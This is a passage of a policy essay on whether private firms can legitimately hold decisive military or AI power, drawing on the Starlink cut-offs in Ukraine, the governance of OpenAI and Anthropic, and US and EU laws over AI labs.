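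The operating arrangement could also apply to AI, at least for models built for the military. The government would own the data center and control the only copies of those models, while a lab's employees trained and ran them under federal rules. This would satisfy premise (4), which bars companies from holding decisive power, without turning researchers into civil servants. But the government would still depend heavily on the lab. When General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, it took over reactors and designs that the government already owned. A company replacing an AI lab would need the first lab's weights, code and training methods, and probably many of its researchers, who could decline to move.

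## Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, an internet service that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs through thousands of satellites in low orbit. A Ukrainian unit may own its terminal, a small dish, but the terminal works only if SpaceX's network accepts its signal. The company can switch off coverage over an area ("geofencing"), shut out particular terminals, or refuse service to any terminal moving above a set speed. These restrictions take effect at once, whereas an F-35 would keep flying for a while if Lockheed Martin stopped supporting it.

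### How the army came to depend on it

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter for terminals. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. A Reuters (2025) investigation based on more than three dozen interviews found documents showing that SpaceX had been discussing service in Ukraine with the US government before the invasion.

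By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals. Poland bought about half of them and paid their subscriptions, and SpaceX, the United States and Germany supplied others. Commanders used the terminals to communicate with the front line, drone pilots to watch video and find targets, and artillery crews to aim. In mid-2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, a European service and the most advanced competitor, had about 650.

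Nobody had planned Ukraine's dependence on Starlink. In the first year of the war, SpaceX and foreign donors covered much of the cost, and no public contract obliged the company to support any particular operation.

### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published a year later, claimed that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast, causing the drones to lose their connection and wash ashore. Musk answered that the areas "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", as quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

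Isaacson then corrected himself, writing that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk refused when they asked him to enable it. In a second post, which Fortune (2023) reproduced, Isaacson said he had mistakenly thought Musk made the policy on the night of the attack, but that Musk "now says" it was already in force.

Musk agrees that he refused. KRDO quotes him as saying he received an "emergency request from government authorities" and that granting it would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". It is less clear why there was no coverage to begin with. The *Washington Post*, which had printed an extract from the book, said in a correction quoted by The Daily Wire that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast. Musk says nobody had ever turned it on. The difference matters because disabling coverage in advance would also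 have been a military decision. Both the original account and the correction rely heavily on Musk's word.

Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving occupied Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn the service on. No such order is on the public record.

### The reported cut-off near Kherson

The second episode is more serious, if it happened as Reuters describes. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was trying to retake territory. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One person said this happened on 30 September 2022, and the other two said around then.

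Witnesses in Ukraine confirm the outage. A military signals specialist in the south said it lasted several hours, and a drone expert there said hers lasted several days. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that artillery units struggled to hit their targets and that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

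SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error, and Musk did not respond. He had written in March 2025 that "we would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish why he gave the order or how far the outage extended. Its three sources thought he feared nuclear retaliation. President Putin had threatened it on 21 September, and some senior American officials were also worried about it.

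The sources are anonymous, but three people inside or close to the company gave consistent accounts, and people at the front noticed the effects. An order from Musk is therefore the more likely explanation, despite SpaceX's general denial. Musk's refusal near Crimea left the Ukrainians with the coverage they already had, whereas soldiers near Kherson had planned an advance around Starlink and lost it without warning during the fighting.

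### Contracts, Starshield and Russian terminals

In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. A few months later the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Ukraine's service, which the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million. The Pentagon did not publish the terms, so Ukrainians could not read the conditions of the service.

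SpaceX also developed Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces, whose biggest customer is the Pentagon. Starshield relies on the commercial network, so Musk's claim that the US government owns and controls it is at best partly true. According to *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*, a report by the Czech public television channel ČT24, there are hundreds of Starshield satellites and about 11,000 Starlink satellites, and the two kinds pass data to each other by laser.

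| Question | Terminal with a Ukrainian unit | Commercial Starlink satellites | Dedicated Starshield satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it? | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Who owns it? | Ukraine or a donor | SpaceX | US government |
| Who physically holds it? | The unit | SpaceX | US government, on Musk's account |
| Who decides on its use? | Ukraine, where the network allows | SpaceX, within its contracts | US government |
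| Who can refuse or disable it? | SpaceX | SpaceX | US government, on Musk's account |

So the American government can own every satellite in the last column and still depend on SpaceX to carry the traffic.

SpaceX's control over Starlink has also helped Ukraine, because the company can disable terminals that Russian forces acquire. Russia has not licensed Starlink, but its troops obtained terminals through middlemen, and in 2024 the Pentagon said it was working with SpaceX and Ukraine to block them. After Russian attack drones began carrying terminals, SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry restricted service in early 2026 to terminals that Ukraine had registered. From February, SpaceX also limited commercial terminals over Ukraine to travel speeds of 70 to 90 kilometers an hour, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser quoted in Censor.NET's *Ukraine is physically unable to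 use commercial Starlink for strikes*.

European governments looked for substitutes. The European Union has GOVSATCOM, which pools satellite capacity from member states and companies, and plans its own constellation, IRIS², for around 2030. Ukraine expressed interest in the European projects, but a senior official told Reuters that alternatives take time and money, while with Starlink "we have a working system".

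### The slowdown of late 2026

In the summer of 2026, Ukraine wanted to use Starlink to guide drones inside Russia, where the service does not operate. Fortune (2026) reported that President Zelensky asked President Trump and other American officials to help get Musk's permission. The Financial Times then reported that Musk was willing to allow this if Kyiv first asked Trump, according to 24 Канал's *Маск готов разрешить удары по России через Starlink, но при одном условии*.

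Ukraine's existing service then got worse. Around 14 October, military terminals stopped working on anything moving faster than about 160 kilometers an hour, and one Ukrainian corps reported disconnections at 110 to 120, according to Ynet's *Ukraine accuses US of helping Russia as Starlink restrictions disrupt drone attacks*. The limit disrupted strikes in occupied territory and hampered the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Trump had been pressing Kyiv to stop bombing Russian refineries, which made it plausible that the United States had imposed the limit as a punishment. But Ukraine did not use Starlink for those long-range attacks, as Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* points out.

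Musk wrote that any limits on Starshield were up to the US military and "ultimately POTUS" (the president). Two American officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House but did not name who gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Trump told reporters that "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon".

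On 20 October, the *Wall Street Journal* and CBS News, in *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, reported that Musk had made the decision to restrict access. The *Journal*'s sources disagreed about Trump's role. One said that the two men spoke before the slowdown, while some officials insisted that Musk had acted alone, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted*. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, denied that the Pentagon had given any instructions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that SpaceX was a private company and that the president did not run it and could not tell it what to do, as the Slovenian site 24ur reported in *Za upočasnitvijo Starshielda naj bi stal Elon Musk*.

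Musk later acknowledged a restriction, but only on commercial Starlink. He said Ukraine had broken the terms of use by using it for "offensive drone strikes" and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole". Beskrestnov replied that commercial terminals were already too slow for such strikes. Full speed returned on 24 October, but Zelensky reported new limits on 12 November.

By 27 November service was back to normal over territory that Ukraine held, though not over occupied areas, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо*. Ukrainian interceptors therefore could not catch the fast drones until they had crossed the front, which was often too late. On 1 December a NATO official said that the alliance still could not tell who was making the decisions. Kyiv's account is that SpaceX cited a technical issue, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*

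The status of Ukraine's Starshield contract is also in dispute. A senior Ukrainian diplomat said in November that the contract, which is with the US government, would expire in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Rubio said on 2 December that the Starshield contracts were not yet final and the system was not yet operating. He may have meant a new agreement, but his statement is hard to reconcile with seven weeks of complaints about an existing service.

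Congress has not received an answer either. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), they wrote that Ukraine's service previously had no speed limit and that the US Space Force administered at least some of the contracts. The inspector general replied that the Air Force was better placed to answer, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026).

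This confusion is a problem for the second step of the legitimacy argument, which requires the holder of decisive power to answer to the public. If Rubio is right, a company changed a military service during a war and the government that paid for it had no say. If Musk is right about Starshield, someone in government made the change and the administration has denied it. Splitting control between a state and a company can check both, but here it has let each blame the other.

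### An owner's war, or a bad contract?

The best evidence for the claim that an unelected owner made decisions of war and peace comes from Kherson. The natural remedy is public ownership of the network, but the sea drones might well have lost their connection under a public owner too. Ukraine could not have built such a network, so the owner would have been the United States, and President Biden would have decided whether to extend coverage to Sevastopol. Some of his officials shared Musk's fear of escalation, and Washington did not let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia until 2024.

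American voters could have held Biden responsible, but Ukrainians could not have removed either him or Musk, and on Pettit's account they would have been at the mercy of whoever controlled the network. If the officials who blamed the White House for the October slowdown are right, public control gave Ukraine no protection.

Musk's defenders say that he declined to extend Starlink service to support an attack that no contract or government instruction covered, and that the remedy was a better contract. This is the more convincing account of the Crimea episode. Providing a country with internet access does not oblige a company to help it sink a fleet. Russia had also warned the United Nations that month that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could become a legitimate target. Kennedy objects in *Isaacson's screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book* that Musk was still "freelancing his own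 foreign policy". That is fair, but the government had left him considerable room to do so.

The defense is weaker for Kherson, where SpaceX reportedly withdrew a service that soldiers were already using. It must also account for 2026, when the Pentagon had been paying for years. VietNamNet's *Mỹ cảnh báo xét lại ngân sách cho SpaceX* reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to know whether SpaceX broke its Pentagon contract or used rights that the contract gave it. If it used its rights, better terms would help. A contract could name the only official allowed to order restrictions, require notice to users, and give the government a record of every change. If SpaceX broke the contract, stricter wording would have done little for a drone crew that had just lost its signal, because courts take months to enforce a contract and the crew would have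 needed the signal back within minutes.

The government can also threaten to stop paying. Himes, who is due to become the committee's chairman in January 2027, wrote that it could not authorize money for "government systems that the government will not fully control", according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). But the United States also depends on SpaceX. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already considered whether it counted as notice of termination.

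Both remedies are weak while there is only one supplier. With a second network, Ukraine could have switched when the first one failed, whoever owned it and whatever the contract said. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that a country at peace wants the best product at the best price, but "in wartime, you want redundancy". Ukraine is now finding ways around the limits, and its NATO allies want their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*).

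This counts against premise (5), that only state ownership or operation is enough. Competing private networks could remove one owner's veto without a change of ownership. However, a government has to arrange the alternative before it needs it, whether it fears that a satellite company will cut coverage or that an AI supplier will disable its model. Ukraine started with the only network that worked, and nearly five years later it still has no full replacement.

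## OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

Elon Musk could set limits on Starlink largely by himself because he controls SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have a better safeguard than an owner's good intentions. At each company, a body meant to serve humanity rather than investors chooses all or most of the directors. If such a body could act for the public, a company might be fit to hold decisive military power, and the third step of the legitimacy argument would fail.

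Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and his colleagues soon worried about how much power he might get. In September 2017, when they were planning a for-profit company, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder, to warn that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email, Sutskever asked Sam Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk left the board in early 2018, and Altman became chief executive the next year.

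### The charter and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. It also wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, and normally that person can sue if you don't. Humanity can't sue, so OpenAI's pledge was closer to a statement of intent than to an enforceable duty.

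OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for computing. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and OpenAI said the company's main obligation was to advance the charter's aims. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting this, and OpenAI capped the profits they could make. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust any one person with this technology. He said the board could fire him and that he thought this was important.

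On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and staff who held valuable equity. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. A law firm hired by the new board later attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

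Aschenbrenner was referring to this failure when he said the labs' internal checks collapsed at their first test. Many people concluded that investors had overridden the mission, but the directors also weakened their own position by giving almost no reasons for their decision, which employees could reasonably have thought was a mistake. Either way, the board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. It lacked the obedient staff that Weber said a ruler needs.

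OpenAI's employees decided the outcome of the 2023 dispute between the board and the chief executive, and no public official had a formal part in it. A future dispute might go differently if AI makes most employees dispensable, as Aschenbrenner expects. Neither a board nor an executive would then need to fear a walkout, and the result would depend more on who could log in to the servers.

### The restructuring of October 2025

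In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would hold shares in the company but no longer control it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. It argued that giving up control would violate the duty owed to the public, as the nonprofit's beneficiaries, and make it harder for the two officials to protect them. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

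The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation has a special right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order precautions and halt the release of a model that the company's own risk rules would allow. The committee's chairman may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

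These conditions are stricter than anything in the charter, but they rely on a foundation that is not very separate from the company. When the deal closed, every member of the foundation's board, including Altman, was also a director of the company, except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chairman. The power to remove the company's directors therefore lay mostly with those same directors. Delaware modestly improved this by requiring at least two foundation directors from outside the company's board within a year, counting Kolter. The foundation's directors also choose their own successors.

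Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money for. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so no court decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to him. Musk could at least bring a claim as a donor, while a citizen who had given OpenAI nothing would have had to rely on the attorneys general.

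OpenAI has meanwhile loosened its voluntary promises. In its earliest filings it described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 it published new principles. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* reports that they leave out the duty to humanity and the promise to stop competing. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* adds that OpenAI now makes suggestions to the whole industry instead of making commitments of its own. OpenAI could do this because it had written the promises itself. The 2025 conditions would be harder to drop, because two elected officials can go to court over them.

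### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. After OpenAI dismissed Altman, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't.

Anthropic is a Delaware public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). OpenAI Group has the same legal form. This form protects directors who give up some profit for safety, but it hardly forces them to do so. Stockholders can sue over the balance only if they hold enough stock, and the people the company affects can't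 sue over it at all.

The company's main innovation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023. In an ordinary company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and often pay them in shares. The trust removes most of the board from that arrangement:

1. The trust holds a single "Class T" share, which carries no right to profits.
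2. With that share, the trustees elect and can remove four of the seven directors.
3. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose future trustees themselves.
4. The board chooses the chief executive. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trustees cannot dismiss him directly, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it.

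Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The trustees are distinguished, but nobody outside Anthropic and the trust had a vote on their appointment.

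### The founders' share

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, according to *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

The prospectus gives the founders more control than the trust's publicity suggests. Founder LLC holds one "Class F" share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them control its share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Together they own only about 10 percent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion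 in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the combined vote of everyone else who buys ordinary shares at 49.9 percent, which is too little to outvote Founder LLC.

The founders lose this power when two or fewer of them, or of their successors, remain. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause.

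Stockholders can also change the trust, though the exact rules have always been hard to find. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation from before the share sale, and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold for amendments at 85 percent of the voting power since November 2025, and at 75 percent before then under one of two possible routes.

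The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, since the share sale, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get a special class of share for this purpose, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and staff beat the board by threatening to leave. Israel may have been right that this crisis could not happen at Anthropic, but partly because the founders and employees there could defeat the trustees by voting, without threatening to leave.

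### What the trust has done so far

The trustees have never publicly overruled Anthropic's management. For part of 2026 they lacked the board majority they were entitled to elect. In early October, according to loops, one of their four seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the trustees and three elected by stockholders. If those six had split evenly, the chief executive would have broken the tie.

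Anthropic has given up some business in the name of safety. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and told investors that it had not built image or video generators because it wanted the computing power for research and safety. Both decisions count in its favor, although a company might also skip image generation to concentrate on what it does best. As far as outsiders can tell, the executives made both decisions, so neither is much evidence of whether the trustees could force a decision that the executives opposed.

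Commercial pressure also comes from Anthropic's financial commitments, not only from its stockholders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A trustee who wanted to withdraw the company's best model would have to consider those commitments, no matter who controlled the votes. Anthropic also had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably afford a pause of some months, but it could not afford one of several years.

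### Good aims and a right to rule

| Question | OpenAI Foundation's directors | Anthropic's trustees | Anthropic's founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The existing directors | The existing trustees | Nobody; they started the company |
| What do they control? | The company's whole board | Four of seven board seats | The other three seats and most stockholder votes |
| Who can check them? | Two attorneys general, mainly on the charitable purpose | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | The trustees, through their board majority |
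| Can the public remove them? | No | No | No |
| What happened when they were tested? | Fired Altman in 2023 and had to take him back | No public test | No public test of their new powers |

The public did not choose the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit or the trustees of Anthropic's trust. The closest thing to public authorization is the approval of OpenAI's restructuring by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected. But they were deciding whether a charity's assets would still serve its purpose. Nobody asked them whether OpenAI should hold a capability that could coerce the government, which would be an odd question for a state official to decide.

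Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if that is true, they would still need consent, just as the surgeon best equipped to perform an operation needs the patient's. Kindness does not remove this need for Cordelli's warlord, and Pettit would not accept good character as sufficient either.

Burke would have asked who can hold the trustees accountable. The people who can overrule them are the founders and employees of the company they supervise. Humanity is the intended beneficiary but cannot enforce this trust, just as Indians could not enforce the East India Company's.

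Defenders of these structures can reply that their purpose is to stop investors from pushing a company into recklessness, not to replace elections. Both probably do some good compared with an ordinary corporation. If Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons, angry stockholders can't elect a board that will release it. Volokh's advice to compare institutions with their real alternatives favors this defense, because the usual alternative to a lab with a trust is a lab without one.

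That is a good reason to prefer such companies to their competitors, but anyone who gives it accepts the third step of the legitimacy argument. If the trustees are there only to restrain profit-seeking, the authority to hold decisive power has to come from someone else.

Protecting managers from stockholders also has a drawback, because stockholders are among the few outsiders who can normally remove managers, and they sometimes favor caution. The Straits Times cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at its annual meetings. If Anthropic's founders became reckless, public stockholders could not vote them out, so the trustees would have to act, and it isn't clear they could win.

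Some of these defects would be fairly easy to fix. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement and let people outside the company appoint some of the trustees. OpenAI's foundation could stop sharing most of its directors with the company it supervises. A state equity stake with voting rights would go further. These changes would not amount to an election, but they would help if legitimacy comes in degrees, as Cordelli says.

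### What the leaders say about their own power

In November 2025, a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Altman. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

He returned to this in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He lists those who might use powerful AI to seize or abuse power, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, other autocracies with large data centers, and finally AI companies, which he admits is awkward for someone in his job to say. The companies control the data centers, know the models best, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of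 what a company would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its users.

Amodei wants the public to examine how AI companies are governed. He also suggests that the companies promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda in their own favor. These are sensible promises, and the first two address the kind of coup that Aschenbrenner imagined. But OpenAI's new principles show that a promise a company makes to itself may not last. Amodei does suggest that companies might write these promises into their corporate governance.

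Nine months later, Anthropic filed a prospectus that gave Amodei and six colleagues most of the stockholder vote. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that in the same document the company warned that AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order". Someone can consistently believe that nobody elected them and still prefer to keep control, if they expect whoever replaced them to be worse. But most people with power believe this about their successors, and the belief doesn't give them a right to that power. Amodei's strongest reason for thinking that a company would not seize power is that the law forbids most of the steps involved, and that restraint comes from the state rather than from Anthropic's trust.

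## Public law over AI companies and the security incidents of 2026

Amodei points out that the law forbids most of what a company would have to do to seize power. This is also the best reply to the third step of the legitimacy argument, which holds that companies do not answer to the public. On this view, a lab is no more sovereign than an airline. OpenAI, for example, has no territory, courts or soldiers. Police with a warrant can enter its offices, judges can freeze its accounts, and an employee who helps to break into a bank's computers can go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Legislatures can tighten the rules without waiting for a charter to expire.

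Obeying the law does not give a lab the public authorization that premise (2) also requires. But on Pettit's account, good enough law would resolve the question of legitimacy, so a lot depends on what existing law lets officials do.

### Safety and disclosure duties

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion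 of property, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

Unlike OpenAI's charter, an SB 53 framework is enforceable, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses what to promise in its framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

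| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main safety duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California's | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
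| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, Commission enforcement in August 2026 |

A European fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission can also make a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. These powers go well beyond requiring disclosure, but they apply to models offered in Europe. The Commission would have much less to act on if a lab kept a dangerous model for its own use in San Francisco.

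Illinois became the first American state to require outside safety audits with its SB 315 of 2026, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. California instead regulated the auditors, through two laws signed together in September 2026. AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from conducting certain AI audits starting 1 January 2029, and it bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, said that the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers. Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor, though an audit can reduce a company's liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying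 Independent AI Auditors* explains.

Military use is mostly outside these laws. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever uses them. Both exclusions are understandable, since California should not control the Pentagon's purchasing and European governments wanted to keep control of defense. But they leave military use, which concerns the labs' critics most, to national governments.

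### What a president could order

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, and the accord technology leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* notes. A president who wanted to direct a lab would have to use older statutes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is probably the most powerful public law over AI companies. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts that promote the national defense, and to fill them before its other orders. Willful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry, which was the basis for the reporting rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

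Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years, but the powers to give orders priority and to fund production are very probably still in force. Both lapse on the same date, and in October 2026 the administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. President Trump's use of the Act for munitions in 2026 is poor evidence that these powers are in force. He invoked the section on voluntary agreements between companies, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. That section does not expire.

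The Defense Production Act would almost certainly cover a Pentagon order for priority delivery of the same model that a lab sells to banks. It is much less clear that the Pentagon could demand a model without the lab's usage restrictions, or one retrained to stop refusing requests. Federal regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A lab would argue that an unrestricted model is a different product. The government would answer that it is the same product with a few settings changed, and that a limit on military operations is not an ordinary term of sale. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026, but the Act doesn't settle this dispute.

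The Act's section on voluntary agreements might be more useful for safety, though the labs would still have to want an agreement. Labs that agreed among themselves to slow down could face antitrust suits, but the Act gives companies a defense against such suits when they carry out an agreement made under it.

In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the Act has become a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. His account weakens the case that the Act makes the labs answer to the public. A president can issue an order under it without asking Congress first, so the Act makes companies answer to the president, who answers to the public mainly at elections.

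Other federal powers reach the labs only in part:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. He could cut off a lab's customers or investors abroad, but the Act gives him little hold over a wholly domestic business. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also held that it does not authorize tariffs.
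- Export controls can stop a lab from sending weights abroad or showing controlled technology to foreign employees at home. The Biden administration's export rule, since scrapped, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Such rules decide who else may receive a model and leave the lab free to keep it.
- Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. The inventor can claim compensation. A lab can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and labs already keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets.

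### The steel mills and the price of a lab

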